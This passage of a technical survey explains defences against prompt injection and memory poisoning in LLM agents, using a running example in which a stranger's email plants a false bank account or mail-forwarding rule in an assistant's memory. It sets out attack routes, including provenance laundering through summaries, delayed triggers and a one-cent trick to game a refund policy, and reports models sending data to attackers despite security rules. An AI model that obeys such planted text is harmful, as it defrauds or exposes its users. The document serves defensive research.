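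Only one AgentDojo injection counted as successful against TACIT. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but the attack counted because the agent quoted that hotel's reviews, which contained an attacker's recommendation of another hotel.

The AgentDojo tests provide less evidence about local purity than the secret-folder tests do. According to the agent's instructions, side effects inside a `map` function would run immediately, and the published definitions of the tools for sending money and mail do not mention a capability. The agent could apparently take actions inside these functions that strict purity would rule out. If so, much of the protection came from keeping the injected text away from the main model.

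### What the compiler cannot check

TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, the library, the program that runs the code and the helper model. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines, so people can review it closely. A whole compiler is much harder to review, so it falls short of Anderson's condition that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely.

Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable". *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checker mistakenly treated `Try`, a standard type that holds either a result or an exception, as pure. Code could use the type to rethrow the stored exception, which requires a capability. TACIT also uses `Try` to contain exceptions. Pham and colleagues corrected the type and checked their proofs with the program Lean 4. Those proofs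 cover a small model of the language, and Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument.

Safe mode forbids features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets running code look up program parts by name. An early version of TACIT enforced these restrictions by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. The later guide in Glama's *TACIT* describes an added setting that turns on the compiler's own safe mode.

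Library authors who need the forbidden features can mark their code `@assumeSafe`. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that saves a function's results in a changing table that the compiler does not track. The cache is safe if it stores only earlier results and the function always gives the same result for the same input. A programmer has to verify both conditions. If the cache also passed the last contract it had processed to the next caller, the agent's code would still compile. The builder should therefore add every such module to the inventory of state.

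The same mark can allow a controlled exception. Scala's documentation shows a mail function that prompts the user to confirm each message before calling an ordinary mail library. The agent can call this function but can't call the library directly.

The helper model needs similar scrutiny, because the type of `chat` shows that the function holds no capabilities but doesn't show whether the service behind it stores what it receives. If the service kept one request as context for the next, the answer to an unclassified question could reveal a secret from an earlier request. TACIT accepts any model service with an OpenAI-compatible interface, so a builder could send classified text to a provider that stores it.

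External commands run outside the compiler's control. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox and allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff`, which compares versions of files, and `sbt`, which builds Scala projects. But `sbt` runs code from a project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files could use it to run code that TACIT never checked.

Timing can also leak information. A pure function can take longer when a secret starts with a certain letter, so anyone who measures the delay learns one bit about it. The later guide includes an optional time limit, but a calculation that doesn't respond to the stop signal keeps running in the background.

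`Classified` also protects only secrecy. The guide warns that an agent can wrap any text and write it over a sensitive file, such as the list of keys that grant remote access to a computer. Builders can disable writing to classified files. The guide also describes functions that send secrets to approved hosts, such as when logging in to a service, so builders have to trust those hosts as much as the helper model.

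An injection like the one in Maya's mail can succeed without any type error. If her mail is ordinary text, its type does not show that a stranger wrote it. The code that saves the false rule on Monday and the code that follows it on Thursday would both compile, provided the assistant is allowed to send messages outside the company. The builder can prevent this by giving the assistant a function that can message only Maya's manager, or by classifying the mail so that the main model never reads it.

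### Static and run-time checks

Static checking examines code before it runs, while run-time checking examines the values and actions that actually occur.

| | Labels checked at run time | Capabilities checked statically |
|---|---|---|
| When does a violation surface? | At the forbidden call, when earlier calls have already taken effect | Before any part of the snippet runs |
| What does the check cover? | The path taken in this run | Every path the snippet could take |
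| Can the rule depend on who is receiving a message? | Yes | Only if the type limits the recipients |
| Can the agent define its own functions? | Not in CaMeL, which allows only part of Python | Yes |
| What can go wrong with harmless code? | Labels spread too widely | The capture set includes effects that would never occur |

TACIT still needs some run-time checks. The compiler confirms that code has permission to use a directory, but the library checks each actual path against that directory. It also checks each command and network host against those the code is permitted to use. A rule such as "everyone on the recipient list may read this" also depends on values that may not exist until the program runs.

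The two methods can work together. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding audit logs, limits on how often an agent may act, and controlled declassification to the library functions that every action must use. For Maya's assistant, the compiler could stop the contract from reaching the message tool, while a run-time rule checks where each recipient's address came from.

### LACUNA and programs with holes

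With TACIT, a separate harness still runs the agent's loop. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also from EPFL, instead places the model call inside the program. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type `T`. This is a typed hole, a gap that the model fills with code. When the program reaches the hole, the model receives the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of available variables. The compiler then checks the model's code as if a developer had written it there.

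The new code can contain more holes, so the model can write its own loops and delegate parts of a task. A configurable limit on nesting can stop this from continuing forever.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model must write code that subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and returns the new number. Its code subtracts 50 but returns a sentence instead. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. An ordinary Python program could subtract the money before the error appeared. LACUNA doesn't prevent every half-finished action, though, because code that compiles can still fail partway through.

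With capture checking on, the variables available at the hole also determine the agent's permissions. Code without access to a network capability cannot send anything, even if the agent follows an injected instruction. LACUNA can also put a hole for a trusted local model inside `Classified.map`. That model can read the secret and write code suited to it, but the code must still be pure. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function without seeing the text.

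An agent's memory in LACUNA can be an ordinary table with functions to save, find and delete entries. This makes the memory explicit but not tracked, because the example function `setMemory(key, value)` doesn't record where an entry came from, and the builder would have to add that. An agent can also replace a function during a long session, and later calls use the new version. This can affect future behavior just as a saved note can, so the harness should keep the old definitions too.

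LACUNA did worse than ordinary tool calling on τ²-bench. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. That is a gap of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par". The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code for retail tasks and 89% of Gemini's code for telecom tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. TACIT's better results came from different models and a different setup, so they don't show that its design is easier for agents to use.

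On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, but eight injections succeeded in 1,898 trials. Zhao and colleagues note that the types do not stop an attacker from steering the model into misusing a capability its task requires. They leave it to the developer to give each hole as few capabilities as possible.

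## Guarding memory that lasts between sessions

The types and labels described so far help little after a session ends, because neither FIDES nor LACUNA's example memory records where a saved note came from. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into an agent's lasting memory to influence a later action.

A harmful message has to work while its sender's name is still in the conversation, but a stored note can take effect later, as the stranger's rule about finance did. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) adds that the user is less alert by then. *A-MemGuard*, a proposed defence, points out that a planted record takes effect only in a particular context, so someone who checks entries one at a time may see nothing wrong. If the record leads to a bad result and the agent saves that result as a precedent, later mistakes become more likely. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026)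 describes an attack in which a single crafted email plants a memory that stays inactive until the user raises a sensitive topic.

### How an email becomes the assistant's own note

Suppose Maya's assistant can also pay invoices. A stranger posing as a supplier emails her to say the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number.

| Step | What happens | What still shows the origin |
|---|---|---|
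| Monday, reading | The assistant reads the email | The sender's address and any label on the message |
| Monday, summarising | The model writes a note: "The supplier's account is now 4471" | Nothing, unless the harness copies the label to the note |
| Monday, end of session | The harness discards the conversation | The email is still in the mailbox, but nothing links the note to it |
| A week later, retrieval | Maya asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the harness loads the note | Nothing. The note sits among Maya's own preferences |
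| A week later, payment | The assistant pays account 4471 | Nothing. The log shows Maya's request and the assistant's own note |

The second step drops the record that the claim came from the attacker, so it then reads like the assistant's own knowledge. The attacker doesn't need to break into the memory store, because the model writes an accurate summary and the harness saves it.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent's summaries can launder outside text by presenting it as the user's own. In their example, a web page mentions a workflow to resume in future, and the agent's summary describes it as the user's workflow. Summarising can also remove the suspicious wording that a filter looks for. Memory can misstate where text came from even when few attacks succeed. In one test on tasks adapted from AgentDojo, 8.3% of attacks succeeded,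 but 99% of the summaries presented outside text as the user's history or as something with similar authority.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other ways to launder text. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, or an attacker may plant several items that seem to confirm one another.

### How often the attacks succeed

In *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, Leong (2026) tested a delayed attack over four sessions that shared only a memory database. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found. One document contained a planted rule to copy outgoing mail to an outside address. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked for a status email, and the attack succeeded if the agent also sent it to the attacker. Leong ran each defence 40 times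 on each of nine open-weight models.

| Where the defence acts | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 88.6% |
| The user's message | Two different filters | 88.9% with each |
| Retrieved documents | A trained classifier, or a small model acting as judge | 88.9% with each |
| The system prompt | Four security rules | 77.8% |
| The agent's tools | Removing the tool that reads stored notes | 11.1% |

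The filters on the user's message never received the planted document. Two other filters checked the document every time and never removed it, but both were weak, since the classifier was trained on 60 examples and the judge model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The system prompt told the agent to verify where recalled facts came from, but seven of the nine models acknowledged the security rules and then sent the email anyway, treating it as a legal requirement.

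Removing the recall tool stopped the attack on eight models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had refused to send the email when there was no defence, but without the recall tool it took the rule from the original document and sent the email in all 40 runs. Leong suggests that the model gave an organisation's document more authority than a note it had chosen to store. The harmless tasks in this study still worked without the tool, but when *MemLineage* tested a similar restriction on four workflows that needed stored information, all four failed.

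None of these defences acts when the agent writes the note, and the agent saved something in all 2,520 attack runs. The success rates also overstate the danger to agents in general, because Leong chose models on which the attack had already worked. In the initial screening of 18 open-weight models, the attack always worked on 11, worked half the time on one, and never worked on six. The May version of the study reports no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 in 100 runs each. Haiku saved a warning about the attack instead of the planted rule. Leong has since revised the study under a new title, so these two results are provisional.

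Other tests found that some commercial models were vulnerable. In *MemLineage*, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's message in 5 of 20 undefended trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never tried to send it. In Louck's tests of eight models from six vendors, including Claude Opus 4.1, the attacker's action went through in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. In a separate test, the undefended success rate stayed between 51% and 61% whether the attacker waited zero sessions or eight. These figures show that the attack can work on commercial systems, but they don't measure how often it works today because vendors have since released stronger models.

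### A summary may not gain authority

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), proposed by Xu and colleagues, controls both what enters memory and what memory can justify. It stores each note with its source, trust level, history of changes and risk labels. The model writes only the note's text, and the platform fills in the other fields based on the channel the information came through, so including the words "confirmed by Maya" doesn't make the note more trusted.

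The central rule limits the authority of each claim in a note:

```
authority(claim) ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it
```

Only an event recorded by the platform, such as a user's confirmation, can raise this limit. The event must match the user, the target, the type of risk and the scope of the action. The rule applies to individual claims rather than whole notes, so a note can contain both Maya's preferred payment date and the stranger's account number without giving them the same authority.

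Before a tool runs, PPMF looks for the memories that support the call's arguments. It uses explicit links to memory entries where they exist, and otherwise matches details such as accounts, files and web addresses. If several memories match, the least trusted one counts. It then compares that trust level with the action's risk:

| Action | Lowest trust level that can support it |
|---|---|
| Reading information | External source |
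| Navigating | User history |
| Paying, changing a password or causing another outside effect | Confirmation by the user |

Account 4471 comes from an external source, so the note can't justify the payment. The assistant can still use the note to answer a question about what was in the supplier's email.

PPMF guarantees that outside text can't authorize a high-risk action by itself, as long as the platform's records and risk labels are correct and PPMF finds the right supporting memories. Of 30 synthetic attacks with notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93.3% succeeded without a defence. A prompt filter made no difference. A content filter reduced the rate to 20% but also blocked half of the 12 legitimate actions. PPMF blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action.

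That perfect score is due in large part to the test's design, in which every legitimate action had a recorded confirmation and no attack did. The other experiments are more informative. When Xu and colleagues added readable source information to notes written by another model but left out the gate, 96.7% of attacks still succeeded. When they deleted 20% of the provenance records in a different test, PPMF still blocked every attack, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. Forging 10% of confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and understating the risk of 10% of actions let 11.2% succeed.

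PPMF makes its decisions without calling a model, so the check should take little time. Retrieval may be a bigger practical problem. With 20 irrelevant memories added to each task, 79.4% of legitimate actions succeeded when the harness retrieved 10 memories, and 99.0% when it retrieved 20. Most of the failures occurred because the search missed the confirmation.

### MemLineage and derivation history

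*MemLineage* records which earlier entries went into each new one. The writer signs every entry with a cryptographic key, and an append-only log makes later changes detectable. If someone deletes an entry, the log keeps the original record and adds a deletion marker. Signatures alone aren't enough, because the assistant's signature on Monday's note would be genuine. In the tests, signatures stopped an attack from an unregistered writer but didn't stop either of the two attacks that worked through the agent's own notes.

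MemLineage links each new entry *c* to the entries that were in the model's context when it wrote *c*. Each of these parents *p* gets a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for its influence. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and the new entry takes the worst label among its strong parents:

```
label(c) = max label(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ
label(c) = 0, if no parent has a weight above τ
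```

The threshold τ is configurable. The main theorem is that if every link in a chain starting from an untrusted source has a weight above τ, the last entry in the chain is untrusted too. The proof follows the chain one link at a time, since each parent whose link has a weight above τ passes on at least its own level of distrust.

The guarantee depends on how the system assigns weights. The simplest method, which *MemLineage* calls coarse attribution, gives every retrieved parent a weight of 1. A second model can instead estimate how much each parent contributed, which avoids marking unrelated notes as untrusted but can miss a real link. Suppose the second model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22. If τ is 0.3, this weight is too low to pass on the untrusted label, so the note counts as trusted.

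The harness checks signatures when it retrieves entries, then marks their labels in the prompt. Before a sensitive action, the gate checks the memories that the call's arguments refer to. It can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and have the model try again. It can also replace a suspicious argument with one from a trusted source. For example, if Maya's accounting system holds a verified invoice, the gate could use the invoice's account number instead of 4471.

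MemLineage blocked all three attack types in a simulation with fixed attacks and no live model. Another test ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo against an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results. All six succeeded without MemLineage and none with it. The agent could complete two of the six tasks when the bad calls were refused, and four when the bad arguments were replaced with trusted values. The test supplied those values itself, so a real system would first need reliable sources for them.

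The overhead is small. Writing an entry took a median of 0.21 milliseconds, checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72, and the policy check took less than 0.001. Using a model to judge influence would add a model call to every write.

### TMA-NM and authority fixed at writing time

Louck argues that it is unsafe to decide what a note may authorize from its content or derivation history. Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a note's authority by laundering it, without a trusted party agreeing. Louck's system, TMA-NM, fixes each item's authority when the harness writes it, according to the channel it came through. User messages and trusted tools can authorize actions, the agent's own notes can inform actions, and outside text has no authority to act. Anything derived from outside text keeps that restriction, including, as in FIDES, the result of a reliable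 tool that received untrusted text.

Before a consequential action, TMA-NM checks the value that matters most, such as the recipient of a payment:

```
if no untrusted memory supports the value:         allow
if two independent trusted sources confirm it:     allow
if the user has just approved this exact action:   allow
otherwise:                                         refuse
```

The two sources must belong to different organisations or administrative domains and must not rely on the same underlying data. Two copies of an email don't count, nor do two services that use the same supplier database. A user's approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once, so the agent can't get approval for one account and then pay another.

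Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can move from one state to another. A program called TLC then examined every reachable state of a small version with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. It supported three results:

1. A gate that relies on content, or on derivation links inferred from content, can fail. TLC found a sequence in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
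2. Without a record of origin made at writing time, an untrusted item can also cause a forbidden action.
3. With TMA-NM's rules, no forbidden action occurred in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

TLC also confirmed that each possible step preserves the safety rule, even from states the small system can't reach. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of notes and sessions, but no program has yet checked a proof of the general case. All the results depend on the original labels being correct.

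Across eight models, TMA-NM blocked every direct and laundered attack and allowed every legitimate action that had the required support. Each decision took 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a model that judges whether a memory looks malicious. Louck tried to improve such a judge by changing its threshold, but at least 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded at the settings that let every legitimate action through. The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. A separate test showed that a judge's value depends heavily on the model running it. A judge running on Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack without reducing task performance, while one on GPT-5 chat caught none.

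TMA-NM interrupts the user for approval when an action depends on outside information that two trusted sources can't confirm. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources confirm a value, attacks still failed, but task success fell from 96% to 77%. The system also doesn't restrict ordinary answers, so a false note could still lead the assistant to give Maya bad advice.

Another weakness is that TMA-NM can't always identify which memory the model took an argument from, even when it can read the argument directly, as with an account number in a payment call. Some of the tests relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Attaching labels to individual values, as CaMeL does, would address this.

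### Does the laundering argument defeat MemLineage?

Louck tested the argument on a "MemLineage-style" rule rather than on MemLineage itself. One version of the rule allows an action when the derivation record is inconclusive, and a stricter version refuses it. The table gives results from three models.

| Rule | Attacks after summarising | Attacks through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions with an inconclusive record |
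|---|---|---|---|
| Allow when inconclusive | 78% succeeded | 74% succeeded | 100% allowed |
| Refuse when inconclusive | 0% succeeded | 74% succeeded | 0% allowed |
| TMA-NM | 0% succeeded | 0% succeeded | 100% allowed |

The first row points to a weakness in MemLineage, which by default trusts an entry with no strong parent. *MemLineage* reports that attacks succeeded when the agent didn't record the untrusted parent, when the parent's weight fell below the threshold, or when repeated rewriting gradually weakened the link.

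But Louck's first theorem concerns links inferred from content. Coarse attribution instead uses the harness's record of what the model retrieved, which paraphrasing can't change. The 78% figure therefore doesn't apply to *MemLineage* when it uses coarse attribution and records every parent. In a two-session test of MemLineage, a summary of an outside document kept its external label, and the gate blocked the resulting email.

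Recording every parent is difficult. MemLineage's published software automatically takes a note's parents from only the most recent retrieval. If Maya's assistant retrieved the stranger's email, then looked up something else and wrote the note, the record could apparently omit the email. A strict setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parents, but it blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had directly stored an instruction to send an email. Recording the user's message as a trusted parent would fix that case.

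The trusted-tool attack is harder for MemLineage to stop. *MemLineage* treats results from audited tools as semi-trusted and warns that attackers may influence them, but it leaves the builder to label them correctly. TMA-NM's rule helps only if the untrusted text passed into the tool during the call, not if it was already there. For example, suppliers might be able to edit their own bank details in a register that the builder has marked as trusted. A search using only Maya's request would then return the false account number with a trusted label, and both systems could accept it.

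Some of Louck's other comparisons don't apply to MemLineage. In a reproduction of Trojan Hippo, the lineage rule stopped none of the attacks because the attacker's address didn't conflict with a trusted registry. MemLineage's actual gate can refuse an address without such a conflict, simply because it came from an untrusted source.

The two systems therefore differ less if MemLineage uses coarse attribution, records all parents and refuses to trust incomplete records. Louck accepts that a lineage system based on protected origin labels would meet the requirement, and regards it as a version of TMA-NM.

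### Labels for notes and labels for sessions

A builder also has to decide how much information each label covers. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating layer that gives every memory item its own label and passes that label on to anything derived from the item. In the paper's example, a code-review agent reads a malicious comment and archives a summary. A second agent later trusts the summary and releases harmful code. If the summary were labeled, the second agent's harness could still detect that the text came from outside. The paper offers a design and a security analysis, so it gives little guidance on how often such labels would interrupt real work.

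One label for a whole session is easier to maintain, but an untrusted label can spread from day to day. If Maya's assistant loads one untrusted note on Tuesday, the session becomes untrusted, and so does everything the assistant saves during it. If it loads one of those new notes on Wednesday, that session becomes untrusted too. After a few weeks, most of the assistant's memory might be untrusted because of one email. With a label on each item, the harness can load only the notes it needs and leave the others unchanged.

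Item labels don't solve the problem if the harness loads every note into the conversation, because the output then takes the strictest label among them. The harness can leave untrusted notes out until a task needs them, or keep them in variables as FIDES does. Checking individual arguments also helps. *MemLineage* tested 13 legitimate actions in conversations that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A single label for the conversation blocked all of them, while checking arguments separately allowed nine and still blocked every value the attacker supplied.

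### Rules for a write gate and a read gate

A write gate checks information before the harness saves it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which text enters memory, so a gate on the explicit "save" tool alone may miss some writes. *PerMIT* (2026) likewise argues that protection has to cover the whole life of a memory, not just one turn. The write gate should cover automatic summaries, imported files and messages from other agents too, and apply these rules:

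1. The harness sets the origin from the channel. The model can't set or change it.
2. A new note takes the least trusted label of everything the model could read when it wrote the note, including text from earlier in the session. If the harness can trace individual claims reliably, it may label them separately.
3. A tool's result is no more trusted than the information passed to the tool. The builder also checks who can edit the data inside it.
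4. A missing or incomplete record counts as untrusted.
5. Only a recorded decision by the user or another trusted source can raise a label. Repeated copies of the same claim don't count as separate sources.
6. The harness saves the note's parents and protects the record against changes. The same links later help an operator find other notes derived from a bad one.

The wording of the save tool's description also matters. In Leong's tests, it told agents to save organisational rules and compliance requirements, and the attacker had presented the planted text as exactly that. A builder could limit the tool to preferences the user has stated and require confirmation for any standing rule found in a document.

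A read gate checks a memory when the harness retrieves it and again when the agent tries to act on it:

1. Before loading a note, the harness verifies its record and rejects any note that someone has altered.
2. It loads only notes relevant to the task and keeps untrusted ones out of the planning model's view where possible.
3. It keeps each note's label outside the text that the model can edit. Showing the label to the model may help, but the gate doesn't rely on the model to obey it.
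4. Before an action, it finds the memories behind every important argument and applies the least trusted label among them. If it can't identify the source, it treats the argument as untrusted.
5. It requires more authority for a payment or password change than for answering a question.
6. If the authority is too low, it looks for the value in independent trusted sources or asks the user. The request shows the exact action and the original source, and the approval covers that action only.

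For Maya's invoice, the write gate would save account 4471 with the external label from Monday's email. A week later, the read gate would stop the payment and show her the amount, the account number and the email that number came from. She could then call the supplier on a phone number she already had. If she approved the payment without checking, the stranger would still get the money.

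## Using the recorded history to limit the next action

The read gate stopped the payment to account 4471 because a stranger had supplied the number. For other payments, knowing where a value came from isn't enough. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The right recipient is in the bank's list of transactions, but so are the user's landlord and every shop she has paid.

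A rule that checks each call separately is either too loose or too strict here. The agent needs `send_money` to make the refund, but putting it on a list of permitted tools lets a hijacked agent send any amount to any account. The rule can't specify the recipient and amount in advance, because the agent learns them only by reading the transactions.

A stateful policy solves this by letting earlier calls and their results determine what the agent may do next. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's entries.

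### A policy written from the request alone

Sapien generates a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate language model, the policy generator, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It drafts a policy, checks the draft for mistakes and produces a final version. It isn't given any mail, web pages or stored notes, so an attacker who controls only those can't influence the policy.

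This policy would stop Thursday's copy to the stranger even if the false note had no label, because Maya asked only for a message to her manager. It also limits a model that misbehaves without any injection.

Unlike CaMeL's fixed program, a Sapien policy usually permits many sequences of calls, and the agent chooses among them as it works.

### Tracing the refund

Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy only in words. In Sapien's notation, it could look like this:

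```
list_transactions@tx . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
                                  amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def is_sender(r):  return any(t.sender == r for t in last_week(tx.result))
def is_amount(a):  return any(t.amount == a for t in last_week(tx.result))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@tx` saves the first call and its result in a variable named `tx`. The predicates are ordinary Python functions that check a proposed argument against the saved result. The helper `last_week` selects payments received in that week.

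Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. This one has three states: *q*₀ at the start, *q*₁ after the agent reads the transactions, and *q*₂ after the refund. Suppose Ana sent Maya €40 last week and nobody else sent her anything.

| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after | Value of `tx` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send €40 to Ana | *q*₀ | Denied, because no payment is possible from this state | *q*₀ | Empty |
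| List the transactions | *q*₀ | Allowed | *q*₁ | Ana, €40, and older entries |
| Send €40 to a stranger | *q*₁ | Denied, because `is_sender` fails | *q*₁ | Unchanged |
| Send €40 to Ana | *q*₁ | Allowed | *q*₂ | Unchanged |
| Send €40 to Ana again | *q*₂ | Denied, because the policy has no further steps | *q*₂ | Unchanged |

After a denial, Sapien tells the agent which argument failed and shows it the predicate, so the agent can correct the call.

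Some histories fit a policy in more than one way. If Maya asks her assistant to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, both jobs start with a search of her inbox, and the assistant may do them in either order. A search could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. Each is a pair (*q*, *ρ*) of a state and the variable values saved on the way there. The rule for a call to tool *a* with arguments *p* is:

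```
allow a(p) if some active pair (q, ρ) has a transition for a
           whose conditions on p hold under ρ
```

When the assistant forwards a message, Sapien drops every pair in which that message isn't Acme's invoice.

The refund policy above can't check that the recipient and the amount come from the same transfer, because each predicate in Sapien's language receives only its own argument. If Ben had also sent Maya €900 last week, the policy would let the assistant send €900 to Ana. A stranger could send Maya one cent to qualify as a sender, then receive the €900 that Ben had sent. A stricter predicate could prevent this by refusing every payment if last week's list contains more than one sender.

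### Deferred parts and model-judged conditions

Sometimes the request doesn't reveal which actions the task will need. If Maya asks her assistant to do everything on a to-do page, any tool might turn out to be necessary. Sapien then leaves a hole in the policy:

```
get_page(url=todo_page)@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first, the agent may only fetch the page. Sapien then passes the page's text to the policy generator, which writes a policy for the listed tasks. Sapien inserts it into the hole. In one AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, a simple list of permitted tools left out `send_email` as too dangerous, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the to-do list required. Sapien deferred the decision and then allowed an email only to the person who had sent the to-do list.

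Deferral weakens the protection because outside text reaches the policy generator, which may not resist prompt injection. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, and that anyone who can edit the page could simply add a harmful task. This is convincing if Maya alone writes the page, but less so if it also shows comments from strangers, whom she never meant to put in charge.

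Other conditions are too vague to check in code. If Maya asks for a summary of her notes to go to Alice, a program can check the recipient but not whether the summary is faithful. The policy can use a second model to judge that, giving it only the notes and the proposed email. An attacker may fool this model, but the policy's other conditions still apply, so the agent must read the notes first and may send only one email, to Alice. If the second model is wrong, though, nothing else limits the email's content.

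### How much Sapien's policies rule out

Most security tests plant injections and count how often the agent follows them, so a model that resists injections makes the defence look better. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They trusted the original policy generator, and deferred policies only if no attacker had touched the text behind them. They assumed that every model judge said yes and that any hole filled from an attacker's text allowed every tool. They then decided each case as follows:

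1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy allows the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo provides such examples.
3. If another model, given the policy and the goal, finds a permitted sequence that works, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers judge the remaining cases by hand.

They also ran the test on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so they wrote attack goals that involve misusing each task's tools and data, such as changing a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation.

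| Test | Attacks per model | Ruled out by a list of permitted tools | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| All Toolathlon tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon is a better test of tracked state than AgentDojo. Most AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a plain list of allowed tools already stops them, and Sapien adds only 7 to 10.5 percentage points. When an attack uses the same tools as the task, Sapien rules out about twice as many attacks as the list, but more than a third still get through on the full suite.

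More than four-fifths of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of content, usually text that the agent wrote into a file or message. One goal, which only requires the agent to output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of the successes on AgentDojo. Sapien can't stop that attack because it involves no tool call.

Agents with a policy were nearly as useful as those without one. On AgentDojo they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, and on the full Toolathlon suite their success rate stayed within 4% of the unconstrained agent's. The main drawback is the added time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and writing the policy alone took 148 seconds.

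### Why the agent must not write the monitor's record

The refund policy is only as reliable as `tx`. If a hijacked agent could edit that variable, it could add a payment from the stranger and then "refund" it. The same applies to the automaton's current state, to file labels and to any log the monitor consults. The agent may read the policy, and Sapien puts it in the agent's context to help it plan. But only the monitor may change the record, using results it receives from the tools.

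Sapien's monitor is a Python library in the harness, and Tiffany and colleagues assume that the agent can't bypass it. That is plausible for an office assistant with a few narrow tools, but harder to guarantee for an agent that runs its own programs on the same machine. Sapien also treats a script as one call, whatever the script does. On Toolathlon, the researchers therefore switched off the tool for running Python and used each policy to limit the agent's terminal commands.

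### Tether: following files through shell commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command from a terminal-based agent in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates this activity into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

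The monitor stores a label for every file, a label for what the agent has read, and the agent's current privileges. In one example, the agent may read a confidential inventory but may not upload it:

| Command | Label on the report before | Decision | Label on the report after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed | Sensitive |
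| Upload the report | Sensitive | Denied | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor without state would have to treat them alike. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files. Copying doesn't put the text into the agent's conversation, so the label on the rest of the session doesn't change.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of their test policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly. Random tests and an attacking agent exposed gaps in that translation, such as missed hard links, which give one file several names. Over three rounds of repairs, the attacking agent's success rate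 fell from 40% to zero.

On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new runs.

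Some false alarms are hard to avoid. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

### Kairos: waiting to see what an action does

Tether decides as soon as a command has run, but an action may look harmless until later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code repository. The guide includes a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many honest guides do the same, so refusing such scripts would break ordinary work.

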